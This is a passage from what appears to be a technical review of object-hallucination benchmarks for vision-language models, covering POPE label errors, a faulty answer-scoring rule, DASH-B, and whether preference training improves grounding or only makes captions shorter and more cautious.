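| No | average | 1.7 | 94.0 | 4.3 |

About 140 of the 1,500 objects that POPE counts as present are not in the photograph, and about 207 more are unclear. Most of the wrong "yes" labels come from objects that look alike or belong together. COCO's annotators mistook a scooter for a motorcycle, parsley for broccoli, and a kite carried over someone's shoulder for an umbrella. Most of the wrong "no" labels are for objects the annotators overlooked, such as a person behind glass or a strip of carrot in coleslaw. The random version of POPE has very few wrong "no" labels. The other two versions have more because they ask about objects that are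 common or fit the scene, and some of those objects are there. Ambiguous cases often depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels and dropped the ambiguous questions, which left about 2,700 of the 3,000 questions in each version. They then scored 17 open models against both the original and the corrected labels.

The errors would matter less if they fell evenly on both answers. Suppose POPE wrongly lists a motorcycle as present. It then counts a correct "no" as a missed object and gives credit for an incorrect "yes". Correcting the label removes a false negative from the model that answered "no", while the model that answered "yes" loses a true positive and gains a false positive. F1 equals $2\,TP/(2\,TP + FP + FN)$, and the denominator here is around 3,000. Correcting one wrong "yes" label on which two models disagree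 therefore moves the gap between them by about 2/3,000, or 0.07 points, in favor of the model that answered "no". Forty-five such corrections would move the gap by three points, and the POPE scores of all 17 models lie within 4.4 points of each other. Dropping an ambiguous "yes" question has a smaller effect in the same direction.

| Model | Yes-rate on POPE (%) | POPE F1 (rank) | RePOPE F1 (rank) |
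|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0 | 90.1 (1) | 91.3 (10) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0 | 89.9 (3) | 94.2 (1) |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 52.2 | 89.3 (7) | 89.8 (16) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7 | 88.7 (12) | 94.1 (2) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2 | 87.4 (14) | 92.9 (4) |

These scores are averages over the three versions. With the old labels, Ovis2-4B seemed to miss 206 of the 1,500 present objects and InternVL2.5-26B 98. With the new labels, they miss 56 and 12, so bad labels had lowered Ovis2-4B's score far more. The average number of false "yes" answers hardly changes, falling from 86 to 84 for Ovis2-4B and from 217 to 215 for InternVL2.5-26B.

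Across all 17 models, the rank correlation between the old and new F1 scores is 0.00. On the adversarial version alone it is 0.70, probably because that version's questions about plausible but absent objects already lowered the scores of models that answer "yes" too readily. Neuhaus and Hein found that the rankings by precision and by recall stay roughly the same. The corrections mainly change the balance between precision and recall in F1.

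This matters for feedback-trained models because most of those built on LLaVA-1.5-7B answer "no" more often than their base. Neuhaus and Hein tested none of them, but two models they did test give an idea of the size of the effect. On POPE's adversarial version, LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna answers "yes" to 52% of questions and PaliGemma-3B to 41%. PaliGemma-3B trails by 1.1 F1 points with the old labels but leads by 1.4 with the new ones.

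In Yang and colleagues' comparison, RLAIF-V training lowered the yes-rate by a similar amount, from 45% to 35%, and F1 fell from about 84 to 78. A correction of two or three points would reduce that loss but not eliminate it. The losses in Alqahtani and colleagues' runs were only about 0.3 points, so better labels could easily cancel them.

Label errors also limit what POPE can show about stronger models, because these models make few real mistakes. On the random version, correcting the labels nearly doubles the number of false "yes" answers for most models, so the original labels had hidden about half of these errors. *SpecLook* (2026) tests a system that decides when to take a closer look at an image. The paper examined 234 answers that the system gave without a closer look and that POPE marked as wrong. With the corrected labels, 137 were right, 41 were about ambiguous cases, and 56 were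 real errors. The system presumably skipped the closer look when a question seemed easy, so bad labels probably account for a larger share of these errors than of its errors in general.

### InternVL before and after preference training

Neuhaus and Hein's 17 models include two pairs that differ only in preference training. The developers of InternVL2.5, a family of open models from 2024 with 1 to 78 billion parameters, also released versions trained with mixed preference optimization (MPO). MPO combines DPO with two other losses, one that scores each answer on its own and one that trains the model to imitate the preferred answer.

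InternVL (2024) describes two kinds of preference pair. For questions with a known answer, a model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and a response that gets the right answer is preferred over one that doesn't. For open questions, an earlier model, InternVL2-8B, writes the preferred answer with access to the image. The rejected answer keeps the first half of that text, but InternVL2-8B writes the rest without the image, on the assumption that it will then hallucinate more.

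No labeler compares the two answers in either case, so MPO is not AI feedback in the strict sense, although models write the answers. It is still relevant because training on the second kind of pair rewards text written with the image over text written without it. InternVL's *Mixed Preference Optimization* reports a full set of about 3 million pairs, of which training uses about 400,000.

| Model | POPE F1 | RePOPE F1 | POPE yes-rate (%) | RePOPE false "yes" answers | RePOPE missed objects |
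|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B, before → after MPO | 89.7 → 89.4 | 91.1 → 90.6 | 52.8 → 53.8 | 203 → 223 | 26 → 21 |
| InternVL2.5-26B, before → after MPO | 90.1 → 88.8 | 91.3 → 88.2 | 54.0 → 58.3 | 215 → 319 | 12 → 3 |

The corrected labels more than double the 26B model's loss, from 1.3 points to 3.1. On the old labels, MPO's additional "yes" answers seemed to have some benefit, since the model confirmed 37 more of the objects listed as present. On the new labels, it confirmed only nine more. Most of the other 28 objects were absent or unclear.

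MPO moved these models toward answering "yes", whereas RLAIF-V moved LLaVA-1.5-7B toward "no". The difference may arise because RLAIF-V scores answers by how many of their claims are rejected, while MPO has no comparable scoring.

A higher yes-rate doesn't mean that the models see worse. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell present from absent objects from the readiness to say "yes". Its measure of ability is

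$$d' = z(\text{share of present objects confirmed}) - z(\text{share of absent objects confirmed})$$

where $z$ converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. On the RePOPE counts, $d'$ goes from 3.1 to 3.2 for the 8B model and from 3.4 to 3.7 for the 26B model. The second figure is fragile, since it depends on a drop from twelve misses to three. But neither gives any sign of worse vision, and the lower F1 is what one would expect from a greater readiness to say "yes". *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) found much the same for four other preference-trained models, whose POPE accuracy stays within 0.79 points of a base model adjusted to the same yes-rate.

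The developers reported better results on HallusionBench, the yes/no test with charts and illusions, where scores rose at six of the seven model sizes. The 8B model, for example, rose from 49.0 to 51.4. The exception was again the 26B model, which fell from 55.8 to 55.4.

### Reading the answer from the wrong tokens

A scoring script has to turn a model's output into "yes" or "no". It can search the generated text for either word, or it can compare the scores the model gives to "yes" and "no" as its next token. The second method is easy to get wrong because a model's vocabulary usually has several entries for the same word. LLaVA-1.5 has separate entries for "yes" and "Yes", each with and without a leading space.

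Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, found the problem while trying to reproduce a published result. Their untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 1.2 to 8.7 points higher on the adversarial version of POPE than the baselines they had planned to compare it with. They found a rule in evaluation code that compares token 3582, a lowercase "yes" with no space in front, with token 1217, the matching "no". When they ran all 9,000 questions, the model never produced either token. The prompt ends with a label marking the start of the model's turn, after which the model always wrote a capitalized word with a space in front, either token 3869 ("Yes") or token 1939 ("No").

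Jayakumar and Thilak's corrected rule compares the highest score among four forms of "yes" with the highest among four forms of "no". This recovers the answer the model actually writes. On the adversarial version, the two rules give the following results for the same model output.

| | Corrected rule (eight tokens) | Faulty rule (two tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Present objects confirmed (TP) | 1,174 | 1,438 |
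| Present objects missed (FN) | 326 | 62 |
| Absent objects accepted (FP) | 182 | 842 |
| Absent objects rejected (TN) | 1,318 | 658 |
| Yes-rate | 45.2% | 76.0% |
| F1 | 82.2 | 76.1 |

The faulty rule read every "Yes" correctly, but it counted 924 of the model's 1,644 "No" answers as "yes". Of those, 660 were about absent objects and became false positives ($182 + 660 = 842$). The other 264 were about present objects and became true positives ($1{,}174 + 264 = 1{,}438$). Hence

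$$F_1^{\text{corrected}} = \frac{2 \times 1174}{2 \times 1174 + 182 + 326} = 0.8221, \qquad F_1^{\text{faulty}} = \frac{2 \times 1438}{2 \times 1438 + 842 + 62} = 0.7608$$

The difference is 6.13 points, compared with 5.4 on the popular version and 3.2 on the random version, where the faulty rule misreads fewer of the correct "No" answers.

Scoring can fail in other ways on other models. When Jayakumar and Thilak applied LLaVA-1.5's eight vocabulary entries to Qwen2-VL-7B, which has a different vocabulary, F1 was zero. With entries from Qwen2-VL-7B's own vocabulary, it was about 85 to 87. Searching the text can also fail. For InstructBLIP, the search picked up the wrong part of the output and gave an F1 of 66.7 on all three versions, the same score as a model that always answers "yes". The token comparison gave 82 to 88.

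How much this affected published work is unknown. Jayakumar and Thilak looked at six papers that report adversarial results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The papers' baselines for this same model range from 73.5 to 82.1, and five of the six report gains smaller than 6.13 points. But none states how it read the answers, so there is no proof that any used the faulty rule. Prompts, decoding and numerical precision can also shift a baseline. In their own test, Jayakumar and Thilak stored the model's weights in 4 bits each to fit on a laptop, and the error may be larger or smaller at full precision.

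The fault would distort a comparison most if it affected the base model but not the trained one. Even if it affected both, it would make the base model look far too ready to say "yes", so added caution could look like an improvement. The POPE results for feedback training in the previous section don't seem to have this problem. The yes-rate of the untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B works out at 45% in Yang and colleagues' tests and 44% in those of Alqahtani and colleagues, close to the 45% under the corrected rule and far from 76%.

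Jayakumar and Thilak also tried nine ways of adjusting the model's scores as it answered, and none beat the corrected baseline. One, a control, lowered the score of "yes" by a fixed amount on every question, whatever the image showed. It raised precision from 86.6% to 92.2% and lowered recall from 78.3% to 72.5%. RLAIF-V training had a similar effect in Yang and colleagues' tests. A model can gain precision on POPE without using the image any better, so a precision gain is weak evidence of better vision if recall falls.

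### Eighty familiar kinds of object

Standard POPE, like Object HalBench, checks only COCO's 80 kinds of object, a limit that perfect labels and scoring would not remove. A model that became more careful with only those names could improve on both benchmarks and still be as likely as before to invent an object outside the list.

LLaVA was also trained on this kind of photograph. *LMMs-Eval* (2024) found that LLaVA's training data had more than 20% overlap with COCO's 2014 release and with the question sets VQAv2 and GQA. *Both Text and Images Leaked!* (2024) lists VQAv2, GQA and RefCOCO (a set of phrases that refer to objects in COCO photographs) among LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning data, and notes a potential overlap with COCO's captions. This doesn't prove that the model trained on POPE's own 500 photographs, but it did train on very similar material, so its POPE score probably overstates how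 well it handles unfamiliar pictures.

The model's preference for one answer also changes with the source of the questions. Liu, Deng and Zach (2025) found in *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* that LLaVA-1.5's yes-rate is further from 50% on the POPE questions built from A-OKVQA and GQA than on those from COCO. The model leans toward "yes" on GQA, even without an image, and more so on the harder versions. It leans toward "no" on COCO, with a yes-rate of 41 to 45% in Jayakumar and Thilak's run. Training that only makes the model say "no" more often could therefore lower its score on the COCO questions and raise it on the GQA questions.

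Some newer tests have harder questions but the same source of labels. *Before the Token Commits* (2026) has 2,000 questions about whether an object is present, all based on COCO's annotations. The absent objects come in three grades: random ones, ones that often appear alongside the objects present, and ones close to them in meaning. The third grade may be especially sensitive to labeling errors, because confusions between related objects produced most of the wrong "yes" labels that Neuhaus and Hein found.

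### DASH-B

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, looked for false "yes" answers outside the usual datasets, in a very large collection of web images called ReLAION-5B. They chose 380 kinds of object, including COCO's 80, and searched for images that lack the object but lead a model to say it is there. For each object, a language model first writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest it. One version of the search uses these texts directly. The other turns them into images with an image generator and adjusts the generator's inputs to minimize

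$$L = -\log p_{\text{model}}(\text{yes}) - \log\big(1 - p_{\text{detector}}(\text{object})\big)$$

The first term favors images that make the tested model answer "yes". The second penalizes images in which a separate object detector finds the object, because otherwise the easiest way to get a "yes" would be to draw the object.

The program then retrieves real images that resemble these texts or pictures and keeps those where the model outputs "yes" and the detector finds nothing. Finally, it checks whether the error recurs in the nearest neighbors of each remaining image. For three models, this produced more than 950,000 images in over 19,000 clusters. PaliGemma, for instance, output "yes" for a sausage in pictures of baobab trees and for an apple in pictures of colorful rubber boots. It also output "yes" for a ptarmigan, a bird, in mountain landscapes, possibly because several peaks have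 that name.

People checked ten images per object from the set an automatic search had found for PaliGemma. They found that 5.2% of the images did contain the object and 7.8% were ambiguous. When they checked the 137 "yes" answers from PaliGemma that were marked wrong on POPE, they found that the object was present in 25.5% of cases and that 22.6% were ambiguous. So the errors from the automatic search were more likely to be real than those from the human-labeled benchmark.

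DASH-B is a test drawn from these images. It has 1,341 images that lack the object in question, covering 70 kinds of object, and a similar number that contain it. Two people checked every image in the first group. Each of those images had misled both Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2-VL-11B, two of the strongest open models of the time. The test is therefore hard by design, and its error rates do not estimate how often a model errs on ordinary images.

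| Model | Accuracy (%) | Absent objects rejected (%) | Present objects confirmed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.3 | 77.0 | 95.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 75.1 | 60.2 | 90.1 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 68.9 | 40.9 | 96.8 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, before → after MPO | 71.7 → 69.4 | 47.2 → 42.3 | 96.2 → 96.4 |
| InternVL2.5-26B, before → after MPO | 77.5 → 76.1 | 57.3 → 54.8 | 97.8 → 97.4 |

PaliGemma2-3B rejects 97% of the absent objects on POPE but only 41% on DASH-B. In Augustin and colleagues' results, only the InternVL models appear both before and after preference training (MPO), and both got slightly worse. The 8B model accepted about 66 more absent objects and the 26B model about 34 more, while their recognition of present objects hardly changed. Many of the images resemble each other, so the 26B model's drop could be chance. Still, MPO did not make these models better at rejecting absent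 objects on either POPE or DASH-B, even though its training pairs favored text written with the image.

Augustin and colleagues did not test RLAIF-V or any other model trained from LLaVA-1.5-7B. They tested only models from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't cover the leading systems of 2026 either.

The DASH-B paper shows that training can improve performance on DASH-B without improving it on POPE. It fine-tuned PaliGemma on images from its search, excluding those in DASH-B, together with twice as many images that contained the objects. Accuracy on DASH-B rose from 56.4% to 68.0%, with gains on both absent and present objects. Accuracy on AMBER's existence questions rose from 93.2% to 95.4%, while POPE accuracy fell from 87.2% to 86.4%. Part of the DASH-B gain may come from familiarity with the kind of image the search finds, but that can't explain the gain on AMBER. A small loss on POPE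 is therefore weak evidence that feedback training has failed to improve a model's recognition of objects.

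## Comparisons at equal object coverage

The largest gains from feedback training are in captions, and the trained models' captions usually mention fewer of the objects in the picture. This could explain at least part of the gains, because a model can lower both CHAIR rates by naming fewer objects, even if it sees no better.

CHAIRs, the share of captions with any false object, falls almost automatically when captions name fewer objects. If each named object has a 10% chance of being false, a caption with eight objects has a $1 - 0.9^8 = 57\%$ chance of containing a false one, and a caption with four has a 34% chance. CHAIRi is the share of named objects that are false, so leaving out objects at random would not change it on average. It falls when the omitted objects are false more often than the rest, and false objects tend to come late in a caption. If caption B from the kitchen example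 ended after its first sentence, it would lose the refrigerator along with the cat, the chair and the oven. Its CHAIRi would drop from 12.5% to zero, and its coverage from 87.5% to 50%.

An early experiment showed that hallucination can depend heavily on when a model stops writing. *Less is More* (2024) ranked training examples by how much they harm a model's ability to end its text, then removed the worst 20%. Hallucination fell by 23 to 24%, both per sentence and per object. Removing the least harmful examples instead nearly doubled the model's output length and made hallucination much worse, although the average length of the training texts hardly changed.

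### Stopping the base model early

In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Hansang Lee measured how much of the gain from preference training a base model can reproduce just by ending its captions sooner. The study covers four public models trained from LLaVA-1.5-7B. Two, RLAIF-V and CSR, learned from AI feedback. In CSR, the model scores its own answers with help from a separate program that compares images with text. CHAIR-DPO learned from a reward based on CHAIR itself, and HA-DPO learned from rejected answers with hallucinations inserted. Each model described 500 COCO photographs in detail, then another 500 as a check, and the 1,004 photographs in AMBER.

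A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it can choose a special token that ends the text. Lee added a constant $b$ to the score of that token. Under greedy decoding, this leaves every earlier word unchanged, so the new caption is the old one cut short. The cut comes at the first step $t$ where

$$\ell_t(\text{end}) + b \ge m_t$$

Here $\ell_t(\text{end})$ is the log-probability of the end token, and $m_t$ is the log-probability of the most probable other token. If these are −3.0 and −0.1 after the first sentence, any bias of 2.9 or more ends the caption there or earlier. The same bias applies to every photograph. Lee used half of the photographs to choose a bias that matched the base model's coverage to the trained model's, then compared the two models on the other half.

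Let $H$ be the hallucination rate, $r$ the trained model's coverage, and $S_0(r)$ the hallucination rate of the base model when it stops early enough to have that coverage. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{raw}} = H_{\text{base}} - H_{\text{trained}}, \qquad \Delta_S = S_0(r) - H_{\text{trained}}, \qquad s = 1 - \frac{\Delta_S}{\Delta_{\text{raw}}}$$

Training papers report the raw gain $\Delta_{\text{raw}}$. The stopping-controlled gain $\Delta_S$ is the part of it that remains at equal coverage, and the stopping share $s$ is the fraction of the raw gain that early stopping reproduces.

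RLAIF-V training lowered CHAIRi from 14.39% to 3.39%, a raw gain of 10.99 points before rounding. It also lowered coverage from 80.5% to 68.4%. At that lower coverage, the untrained model had a CHAIRi of about 7.6%, which leaves the trained model 4.25 points ahead. The stopping share is therefore

$$s = 1 - \frac{4.25}{10.99} = 0.61$$

| Model | Raw gain, first COCO set | Gain left | Stopping share | Gain left, second COCO set | Stopping share | Raw gain, AMBER | Gain left | Stopping share |
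|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 10.99 | 4.25 | 61% | 4.99 | 58% | 4.46 | 3.58 | 20% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 10.49 | 2.39 | 77% | 4.61 | 61% | 4.39 | 1.56 | 64% |
| CSR | 8.90 | 1.28 | 86% | 2.46 | 74% | 3.09 | −0.10 | 103% |
| HA-DPO | 2.32 | −1.49 | unstable | 1.09 | – | 0.89 | −0.14 | unstable |

For the first three models, early stopping reproduces 58 to 86% of the CHAIRi gain on COCO photographs. HA-DPO's raw gain is too small for its share to be informative. On AMBER, early stopping reproduces only 20% of RLAIF-V's gain (95% interval 6 to 37%). RLAIF-V's coverage fell by just 1.8 points, so naming fewer objects can't account for most of the improvement.

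The untrained model can do better than the stopping share indicates. When Lee asked it for a brief description, it hallucinated less than it did with the stopping method at the same coverage, and the difference was clear on AMBER. Taking the best of several such methods raises the share for RLAIF-V on AMBER from 20% to 31% and changes the other shares by at most four points.

CHAIRi may also flatter the trained models in this comparison, because it counts every mention of an object and more than half of the mentions are repeats. A long caption that keeps returning to the same real dog has a lower CHAIRi than a short one with the same false object. The base model makes 1.07 false mentions per caption on the first COCO set. By a calculation from Lee's figures, CHAIR-DPO makes about 0.23, and the base model about 0.26 when it stops early enough to match. Counted this way, stopping reproduces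 nearly all of the reduction. CHAIRs, which ignores repeats, falls in between:

| Model | CHAIRs after training (%) | CHAIRs of the base model at the same coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 14.8 | 22.4 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 14.0 | 18.6 |
| CSR | 21.0 | 20.0 |
| HA-DPO | 38.6 | 34.6 |

The full-length base captions have a CHAIRs of 47.2%, so early stopping reproduces about three-quarters of RLAIF-V's gain on this measure and all of CSR's gain.

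Comparing captions of equal length would have missed nearly all of this effect. When Lee matched captions by word count instead of object coverage, early stopping reproduced only 0 to 22% of the three models' gains on COCO. RLAIF-V's captions are slightly longer than the base model's (93 words against 90) but name fewer kinds of object (2.2 against 3.2). This may be partly because RLAIF-V filters its training pairs to balance the number of words but not the number of objects.

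A single score that combines accuracy and coverage shows no clear gain either. Lee computed F1 from the distinct objects in each caption, so that repeats do not count. For RLAIF-V, 92.6% of the named objects are real and coverage is 68.4%, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 92.6 \times 68.4}{92.6 + 68.4} = 78.7$$

The base model scores 76.9. The interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 4.0. On the second COCO set, the difference shrinks to 0.5 points. None of the four models gains significantly on either set, and CSR loses 2.0 points on the second.

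### Which objects disappear

Lee also compared the models image by image. Alqahtani and colleagues, whose training lowered AMBER coverage from 51.7% to between 49.6% and 50.4%, had called for this kind of comparison. On the second COCO set, 73% of the object types the base model names are in the photograph. Of those that the base model names but RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO or CSR leaves out, only 39 to 42% are present. So about six in ten omissions removed an error, and the rest removed a correct detail.

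The three models mostly omit real objects that come late in the base model's list for a photograph, as early stopping would. They drop 3 to 7% of the real objects in the first third of the list and 36 to 51% of those in the last third. Beyond this shared pattern, Lee found no sign that training and early stopping omit the same objects.

If the trained models omitted objects only because they stopped too soon, making them continue should recover those objects. Lee tested this by lowering the score of the end token by up to 10, which makes a model write longer captions, and measured the highest object coverage reached while fewer than 5% of captions hit the 512-token limit.

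| Model | Words per caption | Lost coverage recovered, COCO | Lost coverage recovered, AMBER | Added mentions that name a new kind of object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 93 → 98 | 2% | 17% | 6 of 93 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 78 → 117 | 9% | 24% | 38 of 989 |
| CSR | 75 → 90 | 4% | 8% | 19 of 529 |

The extra text mostly returns to objects already in the caption. In one case, RLAIF-V had already mentioned a cake and the people at a party, then added a sentence about the lovely moment a bride and groom were sharing over the cake. HA-DPO, which had lost little coverage, recovered 58% of that loss on COCO. The base model's captions name almost half of the real objects that the trained models miss in the same COCO photographs. So the base model could correctly name many of these objects from the same images, and training made those names much less likely to appear.

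### Matching the yes-rate on POPE

A model can also become more cautious by answering "yes" less often. To test whether this explains the POPE results, Lee added one constant to the base model's log-odds of "yes" over "no", the same for every question, so that its yes-rate matched that of each trained model. Again, half of the photographs served to choose the constant and the other half to test it. For RLAIF-V the results are:

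| POPE version | Base model: yes-rate, accuracy | RLAIF-V: yes-rate, accuracy | Shifted base model: accuracy | Same answer as RLAIF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.6, 88.4 | 33.5, 82.8 | 82.9 | 96.9% |
| Popular | 41.8, 87.2 | 34.0, 82.3 | 82.5 | 96.8% |
| Adversarial | 43.9, 85.1 | 34.6, 81.7 | 81.9 | 96.5% |

By these figures, RLAIF-V training removed about 190 correct "yes" answers out of 1,500. It also removed about 23 false "yes" answers on the random version, 44 on the popular version and 89 on the adversarial version. Shifting the base model's answers toward "no" removes almost exactly the same numbers of correct and false "yes" answers.

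The same holds for the other three trained models. The widest gap is 0.8 points, on the adversarial version, where HA-DPO is slightly worse. Errors in POPE's answer key probably inflate the number of correct answers lost, but they can't explain why RLAIF-V and the shifted base model give the same answer to 97% of the questions, because that comparison doesn't use the answer key. RLAIF-V training seems to have changed how much evidence the model needs before answering "yes", with little effect on its ability to recognize these objects.

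### The same trade-off without training

Developers can also reduce a model's hallucination without retraining it, by changing the procedure that picks each word. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested six such methods on three 7-billion-parameter models: LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP. They use "risk suppression" to mean lowering hallucination by making fewer claims about the image.

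Like Lee, they found that hallucination and coverage usually move together. The correlation between CHAIRs and coverage was 0.73 on COCO and 0.70 on AMBER. Neither is significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a correlation above about 0.75 because six methods and an unmodified baseline give only seven points per model. CAAC and CEI reduced hallucination on COCO while preserving coverage. AFTER and AGLA reduced both, while VCD and M3ID made the models more verbose and raised both. No method both reduced hallucination and raised coverage.

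Fazli and colleagues' results on general ability differ from Lee's. They used MMStar, a multiple-choice test whose questions require the image, and compared each method with normal decoding. Of 18 results on fine-grained perception, only two improved by more than one point, and most got worse. Lee found no significant change on MMStar for any of the four trained models. Lee retrained models, whereas Fazli and colleagues changed how models choose words during decoding, and they limit their conclusions to methods of that kind. Their correlations show that the trade-off is common, but they did not compare methods at equal coverage, so it is unclear how much of any gain would remain if coverage were held equal.

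### Qwen2.5-VL and rewards for coverage

In *Beyond Saying Less*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in several ways. They scored captions by the harmonic mean of coverage and the share of named objects that are real, which has the same form as Lee's F1.

They mainly study reinforcement learning on the model's own fresh answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. In the usual methods, such as GRPO and its variant DAPO, every word in an answer gets the same credit. One false object can therefore count against nine true ones in the same caption, and the model can avoid the penalty by making fewer claims. In their experiments, penalizing only hallucination lowered the hallucination rate to 4%, but coverage collapsed. For detailed descriptions, the average number of separate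 facts per answer fell from 41.6 to 31.7 under GRPO and to 24.3 under DAPO.

Long and colleagues tried to remove this incentive with a method called SCAPO. First they needed labels for more objects than COCO provides. They chose 160 kinds of object that the model often mentions, and another model, Qwen3.6-27B, judged whether each was present in each of 5,000 photographs. People checked random samples for every kind and had the labels redone until a new sample of 30 contained no errors. Training then scores each part of a sentence separately:

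- It gives −1 if the part names any false object.
- It gives −0.1 if the part names no object on the list.
- It gives +1 if the part names at least one true object for the first time and nothing false.
- It gives 0 if the part only repeats true objects.

In caption B, the woman at the table and the cat on the chair would each score +1, and the remark about a refrigerator next to the oven would score −1. The false mention of a refrigerator no longer lowers the score for correctly mentioning the cat. The small penalty for naming no object also discourages remarks about atmosphere.

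| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Caption score, AMBER | Caption score, COCO photographs with 160 kinds | AMBER yes/no accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 64.2 | 83.9 |
| DPO | 77.7 | 70.0 | 71.8 |
| GRPO | 69.9 | 51.4 | 83.8 |
| DAPO | 61.1 | 33.3 | 83.1 |
| SCAPO | 82.8 | 78.7 | 87.4 |

GRPO and DAPO used the same object labels as SCAPO, and both made the captions worse overall. This agrees with Lee's finding that lower hallucination can come with lower coverage. DPO, by contrast, raised the combined score, while Lee found no significant rise for any of the LLaVA models. DPO also used AI feedback, since its preference pairs came from Qwen2.5-VL's own answers with labels from Qwen3.6-27B. However, it lowered AMBER yes/no accuracy by 12 points. A change in how often the model answers yes could explain the drop, but accuracy alone can't show whether it does.

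With SCAPO, coverage on AMBER rose from 64.0% to 73.2%, while CHAIRi stayed almost level, going from 4.9% to 4.8%. Ending captions early could not produce this result, since a shortened caption can't name more objects than the full one. But the result doesn't prove that the model sees better, because the base model may already have recognized the additional objects without mentioning them. A fair test would make the base model name more objects and then compare the two models' hallucination at the higher coverage.

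The yes/no results suggest that better recognition accounts for a small part of the gain at most. The SCAPO-trained model scores 87.4% when it describes the image before answering. The untrained model scores 86.9% with the same procedure, so 3.0 of the 3.5 points come from writing the description and only 0.5 from training. SCAPO also improved Qwen3-VL, a later model, but by less, raising its AMBER caption score from 76.0 to 78.8.

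### Replies to the coverage explanation

Defenders of feedback training can point out that, at equal coverage, RLAIF-V still improves CHAIRi by 4.3 to 5.0 points on the two COCO sets and keeps four-fifths of its gain on AMBER. It is also the only one of the four models with a large, image-dependent preference for real objects.

Lee also tested the remaining gain by adding missing objects back to the trained models' captions. Where the base model had named an object with high enough confidence and the trained model had left it out, a program added a sentence saying that the object was there. On the second COCO set, this raised RLAIF-V's coverage to 79.2%, close to the base model's 80.1%. Of the distinct objects in the resulting captions, 21.6% were false, compared with 24.7% for base captions cut to the same coverage, a difference of 3.1 points (interval 0.3 to 5.2). For CHAIR-DPO and CSR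 the advantage disappeared, with differences of 0.2 and −0.3 points. More than half of the objects added back were false, so RLAIF-V's advantage here comes from the accuracy of its original captions.

According to Lee, Bu and Gao (2026) studied the gain that remains at equal coverage in *What Does Anti-Hallucination Training Buy?* They too used models trained from LLaVA-1.5-7B and cut the base captions to equal coverage. They then measured what share of the remaining removals of false objects a small classifier could reproduce, beyond what random deletions at the same positions would achieve. On COCO photographs, this share was lowest for RLAIF-V, which fits Lee's result that RLAIF-V keeps more of its gain than the other models. After matching coverage, Lee instead tested whether the lost objects return when the trained models write longer captions.

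Another reply is that people may want a cautious model. On the first COCO set, RLAIF-V names about 1.05 fewer kinds of object per caption than the base model, roughly 0.69 of them false and 0.36 true. That is a good trade for anyone who thinks naming a false object does more than about half as much harm as naming a true one does good. F1 can't show whether the trade is good, because it builds in its own weighting of false and true objects. Some researchers train for caution on purpose. In *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026) trained text-only language models to write only what they are confident of and otherwise to abstain, fully or partly.

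Someone who replies this way is defending the trained models' usefulness and no longer claiming that they see better. But a developer who wants caution can get much of it from the base model by adding a constant to one token's score, and can adjust that constant for each use. Retraining fixes one level of caution, and making the model stop later does little to undo it. If a caption leaves out the cat, the reader also can't tell that anything is missing, as they could if the model openly abstained.

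The last reply is that early stopping can reproduce a gain even if training produced it in some other way. Suppose a trained model omits the refrigerator from caption B because it has learned to check the image, and omits the cat for some unrelated reason. A base caption that ends after the first sentence also omits both, so early stopping accounts for the whole gain in the stopping share. Lee makes no causal claim for this reason, and the evidence on length suggests that RLAIF-V did not learn to stop early, since its captions are as long as before and skip objects along the way.

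To find the cause of lost coverage, researchers would have to vary the training and measure coverage. Long and colleagues come closest, because their methods used the same object labels but assigned credit differently. Qwen2.5-VL's answers included less when whole answers were scored and more when parts of sentences were scored. This is good evidence that the scoring scheme can reduce coverage in reinforcement learning. For DPO, Lee proposes training on pairs of answers with similar coverage, so that naming fewer objects no longer helps distinguish the preferred answer from the rejected one.

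## Tests of whether the trained model relies more on the image

Some of the drop in hallucination remains when the base and trained models name the same number of real objects. This remaining drop may not come from greater reliance on the image either, because a model can learn from text alone which objects are risky to mention. Researchers test this by removing the image, damaging it or swapping it for another, and checking whether the effect of training changes.

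### Preference training without images

In an early experiment of this kind, *mDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) trained Bunny-3B, a small vision-language model, with DPO on 10,000 of the GPT-4V-labeled preference pairs used to train Silkie. It then repeated the training with the images removed. The two trained models scored about the same on MMHal-Bench. The paper calls this problem unconditional preference, meaning that the model learns to favor one answer over another whatever the image shows.

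The DPO loss allows this, since any difference between the two answers can lower it. To separate out the role of the image $m$, write the earlier $h(y)$ as $h(y, m)$, and let $\Delta(m) = h(y_w, m) - h(y_l, m)$ be the margin between the preferred and rejected answers. The margin has two parts:

$$\Delta(m) = \underbrace{\Delta(\text{no image})}_{\text{learned from text}} + \underbrace{\Delta(m) - \Delta(\text{no image})}_{\text{added by the image}}$$

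The loss depends only on the sum, so a point gained from text counts as much as a point gained from the image.

Suppose that many pairs of kitchen descriptions differ only in whether they mention a refrigerator, and that the refrigerator is false in 70% of them. A model that learns to avoid the word in every kitchen ranks 70% of the pairs correctly. The lowest average loss it can reach this way is

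$$-0.7\log 0.7 - 0.3\log 0.3 = 0.61$$

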